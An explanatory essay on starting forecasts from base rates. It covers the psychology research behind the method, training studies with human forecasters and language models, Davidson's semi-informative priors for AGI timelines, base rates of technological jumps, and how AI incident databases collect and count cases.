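# Starting from base rates: the forecaster's first step and its use on AI questions

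## How forecasters start from a base rate, and the evidence that it helps

A base rate is how often an outcome occurred among past cases of a given kind. For example, about 62% of American households own a pet, so the base rate of pet ownership among them is 62%. Many forecasters look for a base rate to use as their first estimate, then adjust it up or down based on what they know about the specific case. They use this method on elections, wars and construction projects, and more recently on artificial intelligence, where comparable past cases are harder to find.

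A reference class, or comparison class, is the set of past cases a forecaster counts. An outside view is an estimate based on the record of similar cases, while an inside view is based on the details and causes of the case at hand. The pet figure comes from *Superforecasting* (2015), by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner, in a passage that Econlib (2015) quotes. To guess whether the Renzetti family owns a pet, a forecaster should start with the share of all households that own one, and only then consider what is known about the Renzettis.

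*Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, by Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, gives an example from a 2019 forecasting tournament, which asked whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer-range ballistic missile between 20 June and 30 September. One forecaster wrote about Kim Jong Un's need for attention when he feels ignored, which is an inside view. Another noted that the last known launch of that kind was in 2017, which is the beginning of an outside view.

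A prior is the probability a forecaster holds before weighing a specific piece of evidence. Base rates often serve as priors, but a prior doesn't have to be a base rate. A forecaster who has read a week of news and settled on 30% has a prior for the next news story, whether or not they counted past cases to reach it. *When Should You Deviate From the Base Rate?*, an essay on the large forecasting site Metaculus, points out that people use the two terms interchangeably, along with "outside view" and "reference class".

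### From the psychology of prediction to *Superforecasting*

The method grew out of laboratory work on how readily people ignore base rates. In *On the Psychology of Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1973) told one group of volunteers that a set of 100 personality sketches described 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told a second group the reverse. Everyone then read the same five sketches and estimated the chance that each man was an engineer. The average answer was 50% in the first group and 55% in the second. One sketch, of a man called Dick, gave no clue to his job, so the right answers were 30% and 70%, but the median answer in both groups was 50%. When the volunteers had no sketch, they answered 30% and 70%, which shows that they knew how to use a base rate but stopped using it once they had a description, even an uninformative one.

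Kahneman and Tversky (1977) turned this finding into a five-step procedure in *Intuitive Prediction*, a report for the US Defense Department's research agency. The forecaster chooses a reference class, finds the average and spread of its outcomes, makes an intuitive estimate for the case at hand, judges how predictable such outcomes are, and moves the estimate towards the class average, further if outcomes are less predictable. Suppose an editor expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, while books of its type sell 4,000 on average. He believes he could pick the better seller of two manuscripts 80% of the time. Kahneman and Tversky convert that into a predictability of 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, so the corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies. If he could do no better than a coin toss, the forecast would be 4,000 for every book of that type. They added that nobody had yet evaluated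 the procedure systematically.

The best-known illustration comes from Kahneman's own experience. In the 1970s he assembled a team to write a high-school textbook on judgment for the Israeli Ministry of Education. After about a year, as Kahneman recalls in *Beware the ‘inside view’*, he asked everyone to write down how long the draft would take to finish. The guesses ran from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how similar teams had fared. Fox estimated that about 40% had never finished and that the rest, as far as he could recall, had taken seven to ten years. He rated the present team slightly below average. The team carried on and finished the book eight years later, but the ministry never used it.

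Kahneman's anecdote is weak evidence because the figures were one man's recollection of a handful of projects. Another published version, quoted in the forum post *Kahneman's planning anecdote*, gives an even chance of failure instead of 40%. Kahneman himself calls the outside view's accuracy in this case a fluke. He argues more generally that a well-chosen reference class shows roughly where the answer lies and can reveal that an inside view is far from it.

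Superforecasters are people selected for top accuracy in forecasting tournaments. Tetlock and Gardner made the idea the third of their "Ten Commandments for Aspiring Superforecasters", which is to strike the right balance between the inside and outside views. They describe how Larry Summers, the former US Treasury secretary, would double an assistant's time estimate and then move to the next larger unit, so that one hour became two days. This applies an outside view to the assistant's estimates, and Summers would have reason to adjust less if the assistant kept delivering on time. An Econlib blogger goes further than the book and argues that most people would forecast better if they stopped following the news and relied on base rates alone.

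Advice on unusual questions has changed since the 1970s. Kahneman and Tversky thought many questions were essentially unique, with little or no relevant record to consult, and gave the date of an effective cure for leukemia as an example. Tetlock and Gardner treat uniqueness as a matter of degree and tell forecasters to look for comparison classes even when a question seems unique. That advice is somewhat harder to follow for questions about kinds of AI that nobody has built yet.

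Many guides for beginners now teach this rule. Good Judgment, the forecasting company that Tetlock co-founded, teaches it as a question: "How often do things of this sort happen in situations of this sort?" *A Guide to Making an Initial Forecast* (Tolchard, 2022), written for the RAND Forecasting Initiative, makes base rates the first step of any forecast. The Metaculus essay covers the harder question of when to move away from them. *Move the Market Safely in 3 Simple Steps*, a blog guide for people who bet on the prediction market Manifold, uses an example from poker. A player who needs one more spade, when nine of the 36 unseen cards are spades, starts from 25% and adjusts it slightly from experience.

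### The method, step by step

The first step is to state the question exactly, with an event, a deadline and a rule for deciding the answer. The wording of the North Korean question mattered because the country had fired a short-range missile that May, and another short-range launch would not have counted. The worked example that follows uses the question "Will the prime minister leave office within the next six months?" The country is imaginary and all the figures are invented.

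Next the forecaster chooses a class and counts how often the outcome occurred in it. If the class consists of separate cases, such as households or book projects, the base rate is k/n, where k is the number of cases with the outcome and n is the number of cases. For events that can happen at any time, n is a length of time. If 15 prime ministers have left office in the last 60 years, the rate is 15/60, or 0.25 departures a year.

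That rate then has to fit the six-month window. The usual formula is

P = 1 − exp(−rate × time)

where exp(−rate × time) is the chance that no departure happens in the window. Here rate × time is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125, and P comes to 11.8%. Plain multiplication gives 12.5%, which is close enough. Over four years, though, multiplication gives 100%, while the formula gives 63%. The formula assumes that the rate stays constant, and political departures tend to bunch around elections. If an election falls within the six months, the forecaster would do better to count past six-month periods that contained one.

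Last comes the adjustment, for which forecasters can use Bayes' rule in odds form:

new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are P/(1 − P), so a probability of 11.8% is odds of about 0.133. The likelihood ratio is how many times as probable the evidence is if the event will happen as if it won't. Suppose members of the ruling party have just demanded a leadership vote, and the forecaster judges such demands three times as likely when a departure follows within six months as when none does. The new odds are 0.133 × 3 = 0.4, or a probability of about 29%.

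Now suppose the prime minister leads a minority government. The country has had minority governments for 12 of the 60 years, and 8 of the 15 departures fell in those years. That is a rate of 0.67 a year, which gives a six-month probability of 28%. The same leadership demand raises it to 54%, nearly double the answer from the broader class. The narrower class resembles the case more closely, but it rests on few events: with two fewer departures, the 28% would have been 22%. Kahneman and Tversky described this trade-off for books, where "other books by the same author" is the natural comparison but also the smallest sample. A forecaster who used the minority government to pick the class would count it twice by also using it as evidence in the adjustment.

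*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) examines the US intelligence judgment that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction in 2003. At the time, 8 of 194 countries (4%) had, or probably had, nuclear weapons. Counting chemical and biological weapons as well gives 26 of 194, or 13%. In the Middle East alone, the figure was 3 of 18, or 17%. Chang and colleagues found no sign that analysts had considered any such figure. By Bayes' rule, an analyst starting from 17% needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 95 to reach 95% confidence, and one starting from 13% needs a ratio of about 123. Near-certainty required very strong evidence in either case, so the choice between those two classes hardly matters here. Some strong evidence did exist, as Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s, and a base rate alone would not have settled the question. Chang and colleagues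 also picked the example knowing how it turned out.

A forecaster can also choose a reference class so badly that the base rate is worthless. *Base Rates and Reference Classes*, a chapter from a university forecasting course, cites an article that gave Donald Trump a 3% chance of winning the 2016 election. The article's writer had put him in a class of candidates who are good with the media but "could never be president", a definition that already included the conclusion.

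### Training forecasters

To tell whether any of this improves accuracy, researchers need a score. The common one is the Brier score, the squared gap between forecast probabilities and what happened, averaged over forecasts:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 29% forecast that the prime minister will leave scores 0.08 if she stays and 0.50 if she goes. A 50% forecast always scores 0.25. Chang and colleagues used the original version, which adds up the squared errors for every possible answer, so scores on a yes-or-no question are twice as large and range from 0 to 2.

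Their study is the main experimental evidence. The US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, sponsored four yearly forecasting tournaments between 2011 and 2015, each with 100 to 150 questions on world politics and economics. The Good Judgment Project, a university team that included Tetlock, randomly assigned its volunteers to a training module or to a control group that received no training. The module took less than an hour and covered comparison classes and base rates, as well as averaging, statistical models, belief updating and common biases.

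| Tournament year | Control group's Brier score | Trained group's Brier score | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, probability training | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
| 1, scenario training | 0.42 | 0.38 | 11% |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

It is impressive that the advantage appeared in four separate years after so little teaching. Because participants were randomly assigned, it is reasonable to credit the training. However, the analysis left out anyone who answered 30 questions or fewer, and the people who dropped out of one group may have differed from those who dropped out of the other.

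It is unclear how much the base-rate part of the training contributed, because Chang and colleagues designed the training to win a tournament and never tested its components separately. In the first year, some volunteers instead took a module on scenarios, which taught them to question their assumptions, look for causal drivers and imagine best and worst cases. Its checklist had no item on comparison classes, yet they improved by 11%, against 10% for those with probability training. Trained forecasters also revised more often, making 4.3 forecasts per question in year 3, against 1.9 in the control group. The statistics suggest that part of the gain in years 1 and 3 came from this extra practice.

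The evidence specific to base rates comes from year 4, when trained forecasters could tick boxes to show which principles they had used in explaining a forecast. They ticked "comparison classes" on 580 explanations, and those forecasts had a mean Brier score of 0.17, standardized to account for question difficulty. The control group averaged 0.49. Trained forecasters who ticked nothing are a fairer comparison, and they averaged 0.37, which is still much worse than 0.17.

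But the ticks were self-reports, and forecasters chose when to make them. Forecasts with the "post-mortem analysis" box ticked scored 1.04, by far the worst of any box, probably because people write post-mortems after getting something wrong. Similarly, a forecaster may tick "comparison classes" when a good record is available and the forecast is likely to be accurate anyway.

### Reading what forecasters wrote

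Karvetski and colleagues examined forecasters' written rationales instead of relying on self-reports. They trained a text classifier on 100 pairs of rationales, one with a comparison class and one without. The classifier uses words such as "year", "last", "average" and "below" to give each new rationale a score from 0 to 1. Its scores correlated 0.52 with human ratings, which is decent but far from perfect.

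They first ran the classifier on 27,507 rationales by 485 paid online forecasters in the 2019 tournament. People whose rationales scored higher for comparison classes were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.18. In the older Good Judgment data, covering 1,948 forecaster-years (one person forecasting for one year), the correlation was 0.32, higher than for any other text feature they measured. In year 4, the tick boxes correlated only 0.15 with accuracy and 0.29 with the classifier's scores, so what people ticked was a poor guide to what they had written.

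A correlation of 0.18 accounts for about 3% of the variation in accuracy between forecasters, and one of 0.32 for about 10%. Neither shows that looking up base rates caused the accuracy. People who wrote longer rationales scored much higher for comparison classes, with a correlation above 0.70 in the first dataset, and length is probably a sign of effort. Comparison classes predicted accuracy better than length alone, but so did a measure of how far a rationale weighed opposing views, with a correlation of 0.20. Using base rates may therefore be one sign of a general habit of careful thought. The second dataset also combines untrained individuals, trained individuals, teams, and superforecasters whom the organizers had picked for their accuracy. These groups differ in many ways besides their use of comparison classes.

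One result in the same data counts against the idea that forecasts improve mainly because forecasters cite comparison classes. The project told some forecasters that it would judge them on how well their rationales followed the training guidelines, the first of which was to provide comparison classes. After allowing for length, this raised the classifier's score by 0.02, the same amount as training and as working in a team. But accuracy rose by 0.04 standardized points in the guideline condition, 0.09 with training and 0.18 with teamwork. If citing comparison classes were the main cause, equal increases in citing should have brought more similar gains in accuracy.

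### Telling language models to start from a base rate

Researchers can change a single instruction to a language model and hold everything else constant, which nobody managed with the human forecasters. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 prompts on four models from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 405B. The models answered 100 questions that resolved in December 2024, after their training data ended. The control prompt asked only for a probability. The "Base Rate First" prompt added an instruction to consider how often similar events had happened, start from that frequency, and adjust for the particular case.

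In the simpler of two planned analyses, that instruction lowered the Brier score by 0.016 on a 0-to-1 scale. The models averaged between 0.21 and 0.23, so the gain was around 7%. A related prompt, which asked the model to think about how many of 100 similar cases would turn out a given way, lowered the score slightly more, by 0.019. But the main analysis accounted for the same questions and models recurring throughout the data, and in it the base-rate effect was only 0.011 and not statistically significant. A second study added two early reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini, and combined the more promising prompts, but none gave a reliable gain. Combining "Base Rate First" with an instruction to reason step by step made no difference at all in the main analysis.

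Surprisingly, the "Bayesian Reasoning" prompt, which told the models to begin with a prior and then update it on the specific information, worsened the score by 0.03. The effect held up in both analyses. Schoenegger and colleagues suspect that the models imitated the form of Bayesian updating without doing the underlying probabilistic reasoning.

These results come from old models answering in one pass. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, an Astral Codex Ten post from mid-2026, judged the best AI forecasting systems and the best human forecasters too close to tell apart. Those systems run long research processes with many searches and sub-agents, so results from giving GPT-4o a one-paragraph instruction are a poor guide to whether a base-rate step helps them. In an example from the post, a system from the company FutureSearch gave a 7% chance that a new project would halve the rate of colds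 in the US by 2040. Its reasons included fifty years of failed vaccine efforts and details of the project's budget and timetable.

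## Base rates for when, and how abruptly, transformative AI arrives

Counting past cases doesn't help when an event has never happened. Nobody has built artificial general intelligence (AGI), so the share of past years in which it arrived is zero, and a forecaster using that figure would have to call AGI impossible. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), proposes a way around this problem. Tom Davidson defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He thinks it would probably be transformative, meaning that it would change work and society about as much as the industrial revolution did.

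Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956. Each year this person learns how much research and computing power went into AI, and whether AGI exists yet, but nothing else about what AI systems can do. Davidson asks what probability of AGI this person should hold at the start of 2021. The answer is an outside view, which a forecaster can adjust using the evidence this person lacked.

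### Laplace's rule and its problem

The traditional tool for such cases is the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. It treats each year as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success, and at the outset it treats every value of that chance from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n failures and no successes, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

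1/(n + 2)

This is the same as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. AI researchers usually date their field from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, so by the end of 2020 there had been 64 years without AGI. The chance of AGI in 2021 is then 1/66, and the chance by the end of 2036 is 16/81, or about 20%.

Davidson rejects this figure because the rule gives implausibly high odds for 1956. With no trials on record, it implies that the Dartmouth researchers should have expected a 50% chance of AGI within a year and 91% within ten years. Ambitious research projects almost never succeed that fast. Because the starting estimate is far too high, the estimate after 64 failures is still too high.

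The rule's early predictions also depend on how long a trial lasts, which should not matter. The chance of AGI in the first decade is 91% with one-year trials, 83% with two-year trials and 99% with monthly trials.

### Davidson's four inputs

Davidson keeps the idea of repeated trials but lets the forecaster choose four things that Laplace's rule fixes or leaves implicit. The first-trial probability, f, is the chance of success in the first period of serious effort. The number of virtual successes, v, sets how firmly the forecaster holds to f as failures accumulate. The other two inputs are the date from which to count failures and the definition of a trial. After n failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

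1/(1/f + n/v)

Davidson mostly uses one virtual success, which simplifies this to 1/(1/f + n). Laplace's rule is the special case where f is 1/2.

He chose one virtual success by asking what a reasonable person would conclude from failure. Suppose f is 1/100 and a century passes without success. With ten virtual successes, the yearly chance falls only to 1/110, which he finds too small a drop. With one, it falls to 1/200. With 0.1, it would fall to 1/600 after just 50 years, which he finds much too large a drop because 50 years of failure would not be that surprising.

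The first-trial probability matters most and is the hardest to choose. Davidson estimates it from four reference classes, treating each calendar year as a trial.

| Reference class | What it suggests for f | Weight Davidson gives it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3,000; perhaps 1/300, or 1/50 on an optimistic reading | Most |
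| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Some |
| Other high-impact technologies that scientists were pursuing in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on a stricter reading | Little |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

For the first class, Davidson lists 11 successful efforts, which took a median of 75 years. The list leaves out fields that failed, so he also gives a conservative reading in which AGI has a 25% chance of arriving within a century of effort, which corresponds to f = 1/300.

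The second class has only two clear members, the Neolithic and industrial revolutions. Two events in 10,000 years would suggest a very small yearly chance, but Davidson assumes that such events are more likely in years with more technological progress, which raises the ceiling to 1/130. The third class is a check on the method. If the same reasoning, applied to every ambitious technology now in development, predicted a very large number of breakthroughs, f would have to be too high. The figure for conjectures comes from a study of how long mathematicians took to settle them.

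The class with the best data is therefore the one least like AGI, and the most relevant class includes only a few successes. Davidson calls all four arguments fairly weak and says a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. He settles on 1/300, with a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100.

### Working the calendar-year case

With f = 1/300 and a 1956 start, the chance of AGI in 2021 after 64 failures is 1/(300 + 64), or 1/364. To cover the 16 years from 2021 to 2036, multiply the chances that each year fails:

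363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379

The chance of at least one success is the remainder, 16/379, or about 4.2%. It would be 1.5% if f were 1/1,000 and 8.9% if f were 1/100. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a visual guide to the report, mistakenly gives 4% as the first-trial probability.

The start date matters less than one might expect. Counting from 2000, roughly when a billion dollars could first buy computing power comparable to a human brain's, gives 4.8%. Counting from 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have tried to automate their work since ancient times, cuts the figure to 0.22% if every year is a full trial. But technology advanced very slowly for most of that period, and when Davidson gives early years less weight to reflect this, the figure rises to about 3%.

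If 2026 ends without AGI, Davidson's formula gives a yearly chance of 1/370 after 70 failures, and a chance of 10/379, or about 2.6%, for 2027 to 2036. These are new calculations, not figures from his report. Most of the fall from 4.2% comes from having ten years left instead of 16, as the yearly chance has barely changed. That small change is in the wrong direction, because the formula counts 2021 to 2026 as six more failures even though AI systems improved enormously in those years.

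In 2021, Davidson thought the same blind spot made his near-term figures too high, because AI systems were then clearly far from AGI. He suggested that readers who felt able to rule out AGI before some date should count the years up to that date as failures in advance. Ruling it out until the end of 2025 lowered his overall central estimate for 2036, which combines several definitions of a trial, from 8.0% to 4.6%.

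### Counting research and computing power instead of years

A calendar year is a crude unit of effort when a field is growing fast, so Davidson's second definition of a trial is a 1% increase in the total research years ever spent on AI. He sets the first-trial probability so that a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research between 1930 and 2014, gets the same estimate as it did with calendar years. Publication data suggested that AI research was growing at about 11% a year, so more trials fit into each year and the central estimate for 2036 rises from 4% to 8%.

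His third definition of a trial is a 1% increase in the most computing power anyone has used to develop an AI system. To set the first-trial probability, he needs to compare the effects of computing power and research. OpenAI had found that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given score on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, by a factor of 44 in seven years. That is about five and a half halvings, and total research roughly doubled over the same period. Davidson therefore treats one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of computing power.

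The result depends on future spending. The probability is 7% if the largest training run by 2036 costs $100 million, and 13% if it costs $100 billion. He averages these with estimates based on the computation in a human childhood and in all of evolution, which brings the central estimate to 15%.

Davidson, in *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, a shorter summary, sets out the results:

| Forecast | Low | Central | High |
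|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2036, calendar years | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| AGI by 2036, research effort | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| AGI by 2036, computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% |
| AGI by 2036, overall | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| AGI by 2100, overall | 5% | 20% | 35% |

For his overall central estimate, Davidson intuitively assigns a starting weight of 30% to each definition and 10% to AGI being impossible. He then shifts weight away from the versions that gave a higher probability to AGI arriving before 2020.

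Whichever row a reader prefers, the long record of failed attempts to build AGI rules out high probabilities for the near future in Davidson's model but can't justify very low ones. People often cite that record to argue that AGI must be far off. But someone who starts at 1/1,000 a year moves only to 1/1,064 after 64 failures, so nearly all of their scepticism comes from their starting estimate.

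### Does a "first trial" mean anything?

Some readers reject the idea of repeated trials. In the comments on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, one critic argued that attempts at an invention have essentially no chance of success until the prerequisites are in place, after which success quickly becomes almost inevitable. On this view, there is no clear-cut "first trial", and its probability of success can't be used to estimate that of later trials.

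Another commenter answered with the example of Thomas Edison, who tested thousands of materials for a light-bulb filament, each with a similar chance of working. The critic replied that Edison's search was only the final stage of the work, and that inventors in ancient Greece could have tried for centuries without producing an electric light. The critic added that Edison came nearly 100 years after the first research prototype. The critic's argument is stronger, because Davidson's model covers the whole history of a field, not just the final search.

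Davidson can partly answer this by choosing f to match a judgment about a longer period, such as a 25% chance within a century, instead of picturing a first year of research. He also built versions in which AGI requires several separate achievements, so that the chance of success starts near zero and climbs. How the chance changes in the early years makes little difference by 2020. If the chance over the first century stays at 25%, requiring two achievements raises the 2036 figure from 4.2% to 5.4%, and requiring a hundred raises it to 6.9%.

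However, those versions assume the forecaster has no idea how many achievements remain. If three independent achievements were still missing after 64 years of work on each, the chance of reaching all three by 2036 would be 0.8%, even with Laplace's generous first-trial probability. A forecaster who thought one easy step remained would estimate a chance far above 7%. Most arguments about AI timelines concern how much is left to do, which Davidson deliberately left out.

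### How often technologies jump

A probability of transformative AI by 2036 doesn't indicate how abruptly it would arrive. Governments and companies would get some warning from steady improvement, but perhaps very little from a sudden jump. The research group AI Impacts looked for a base rate of such jumps, which it calls discontinuities. It examined 37 technological trends and found ten events that each clearly added more than a century of progress at the earlier rate (Grace 2020, *Discontinuous progress in history*).

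AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated 2020) explains how to measure a jump in progress. The researchers choose a measure, such as the longest bridge span, and collect its past records. They estimate the earlier rate of progress, treating the trend as linear or exponential, and then calculate how many years early each new record came. Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year. A new record of 800 is 200 units higher, which would have taken 100 years at the earlier rate. It took five, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a jump "large" if it is at least 100 years, and "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new record plainly broke from it.

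The ten events are:

- the Pyramid of Djoser
- the steamship *Great Eastern*
- the first transatlantic telegraph cable
- the second transatlantic telegraph cable
- the first non-stop transatlantic flight
- the George Washington Bridge
- the Paris Gun, a German artillery piece of the First World War
- nuclear weapons
- the first intercontinental ballistic missile
- a superconductor that worked at a much higher temperature than earlier ones

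Nuclear weapons are the most dramatic case. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from roughly half as powerful as TNT by weight to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, a jump equal to some 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate.

Other cases depend heavily on which trend one fits. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a curve that accelerates faster and fits the earlier data better. The choice of measure matters too. The first telegraph cable was a huge advance for a 140-character message, but a ship would have delivered a message of more than about 1,400 words sooner.

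Some jumps came when a technology crossed a threshold. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but their speed didn't count towards the transatlantic record until 1919, when one could first fly the whole distance and the record jumped. An AI system that improves steadily could likewise cause a sudden change when it first becomes reliable enough to do a whole job alone.

AI Impacts found no jump equal to even ten years of progress in the two AI trends it checked, chess ratings from 1984 to 2018 and the error rate on ImageNet when the neural network AlexNet won in 2012. The ImageNet comparison had only two years of earlier data. Whether GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, counts as a jump also depends on the measure. It had about ten times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as the largest language model a few months earlier, but its accuracy at predicting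 text roughly followed the existing trend.

### Correcting for how the trends were chosen

About a third of the trends (12 of 38 by the investigation page's slightly different count) contained at least one large, robust jump. AI Impacts picked trends where somebody already suspected a jump, so this share shouldn't be used as the probability of one in AI. The group describes its figures as a loose upper bound for similar technologies. Its yearly rate, about one large, robust jump per thousand years of each trend, is also flawed because some trends include thousands of years of sparse ancient records.

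The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology. Sempere judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably did not. Twelve of the jumps looked big, which gives a base rate of 24%. Sempere then guessed that a third of these 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, leaving 4 in 50, or 8%.

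That is well below AI Impacts' share of trends, but Sempere's yearly rate is higher. Excluding printing, the big jumps took 88 years on average to appear, counting from 1750 or the technology's beginnings, whichever was later. That is about 1% a year for technologies that have a big jump, against 0.2% in the AI Impacts data. For AI, Sempere raised the chance of a large, robust jump to 30%, at perhaps 2% a year if one is coming, and admitted that this adjustment was not principled.

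A researcher from AI Impacts replied that Sempere had estimated how many technologies look promising on a quick reading, while the 32% was the share of promising candidates that survived a detailed check. Eight of Sempere's technologies had been through that check, and three had passed. Setting aside one doubtful case, the researcher put the pass rate at 42% and took this as a sign that 32% was too low. Sempere answered that three passes out of eight was consistent with a true rate of 32%. The researcher also pointed out that many entries on the list were broad fields, such as robotics, which have many chances to contain a jump, so the rate for a single technology should be lower.

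Sempere checked this and found big jumps in 24% of the broad entries and 24% of the narrow ones, but there are too few cases to conclude much from that. Sempere's sample is the better starting point for an ordinary technology, because its entries weren't chosen on suspicion of a jump. Its weakness is that one person made all 50 judgments, mostly from encyclopedia articles.

### Past predictions as a reference class

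Another approach is to count past AI predictions instead of past technologies. If past forecasters usually erred in one direction, a forecaster today could correct for it.

Early predictions of human-level AI seem to have been too optimistic. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed a collection that included 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. More than a third put it roughly 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, and experts' predictions looked much like everyone else's. This record suggests adding years to any new prediction of that kind.

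But because nobody has built human-level AI yet, the only errors that record can contain are dates that were too early. Nobody can yet count the predictions that will prove too late. The past failures show that confident dates deserve little trust, but they can't show that predictors as a group tend to predict dates that are too early.

Forecasts of test scores or revenue can miss in either direction within a year or two, and recent ones have mostly been too low. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) scored 18 months of AI forecasts. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, which by Todd's count they passed by July.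 Todd, who was more bullish than most, predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026, but they had reached 94% by September.

These misses are impressive, but they aren't independent, because they all come from one 18-month boom. A single mistake about the pace of progress could explain most of them. A high benchmark score is also a much narrower achievement than AGI. A forecaster will move the AGI date later after counting old predictions of human-level AI, but earlier after counting recent benchmark forecasts. The recent record is clearly the closer match for a question about next year's test scores, but neither record supports a correction of any particular size to a forecast of when AGI will arrive.

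## Base rates for AI incidents

Base rates are easier to estimate for AI harms than for AGI, because thousands of AI harms have already happened. Databases list these harms as AI incidents, roughly defined as events in which an AI system contributed to harm. But the lists come mostly from news reports, and nobody counts how often people use AI systems without coming to harm.

### How two databases collect cases

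The AI Incident Database, a project of the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, relies on contributors to send reports, mostly news articles. Human editors decide whether each report describes a new incident. They accept alleged harms and near misses as well as confirmed harms. By mid-November 2026, the numbering had reached Incident 1828.

A few people submit many of the incidents. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) found that six named submitters and the anonymous submitters had together supplied 70% of the 657 incidents listed by May 2024. The outlets that appeared most often were American or European.

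The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, automates the process in its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. A news-tracking platform called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event, according to the *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Language models then sort the groups into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) and unrelated news.

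In early December 2026 the monitor listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reported 14,530 earlier in the year, including 5,312 hazards. Many hazards are only warnings. One entry from 2 December covers interviews in which Elon Musk said that AI could lead to human extinction. A count of harms should exclude these entries.

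### What a rising count can mean

Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count mixes together three things. Roughly,

recorded incidents ≈ exposure × harm per use × chance that a harm reaches the database

Exposure is the number of uses, users or systems that had the opportunity to produce the harm. If twice as many people use chatbots and nothing else changes, the number of reported incidents doubles, even though each conversation is as safe as before. The number also doubles if journalists become twice as likely to write about the same harms. The OECD notes that incidents have been getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. The falling share doesn't show that AI is getting safer, because the amount of AI news doesn't measure how much AI is used.

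The last term in the formula combines several steps. Suppose a bank's credit-scoring model wrongly penalizes people from certain postcodes, in a country where little news appears in English. For the harm to enter the database, someone has to notice it (detection), realize that an AI system contributed to it (attribution), and make a record that survives (recording). The record has to reach a person who will report it (reporting). A contributor or news tracker then has to find the report (capture), and the report has to fit the database's definition (scope).

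The bank's case would probably fail at the first step, because applicants rarely learn why a bank refused them a loan. If a chatbot gave an American user a shocking answer and the user posted it online, that case could easily pass all six steps. If half of the cases that reached each step got through it, fewer than 2% of all cases would reach the database. If 90% got through each step, about 53% would.

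Companies seldom report their own AI incidents. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,901 incidents involving companies that file reports with the US securities regulator, and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of them. Press coverage is also very uneven. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database and found between 1 and 58 reports for each.

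Mengesha and colleagues point out that such biases matter less when comparing one year with the next, because a stable bias cancels out, but the biases aren't always stable. Daniel Atherton, who edits the AI Incident Database, became interested in fake election videos in Kosovo and worked backwards through the local press. As a result, at least 15 of the 148 incidents added between May and July 2026 concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurred. Incidents can also be added long after they happen, and the same batch includes a wrongful arrest from June 2021.

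### One entry can cover one victim or thousands

Each incident adds one to the total, regardless of how many people it harmed. In Incident 1485, a woman in Ontario lost $14,000 to a cryptocurrency scam that used a deepfake of a YouTube star. In Incident 1824, a Taiwanese romance scam allegedly used voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people.

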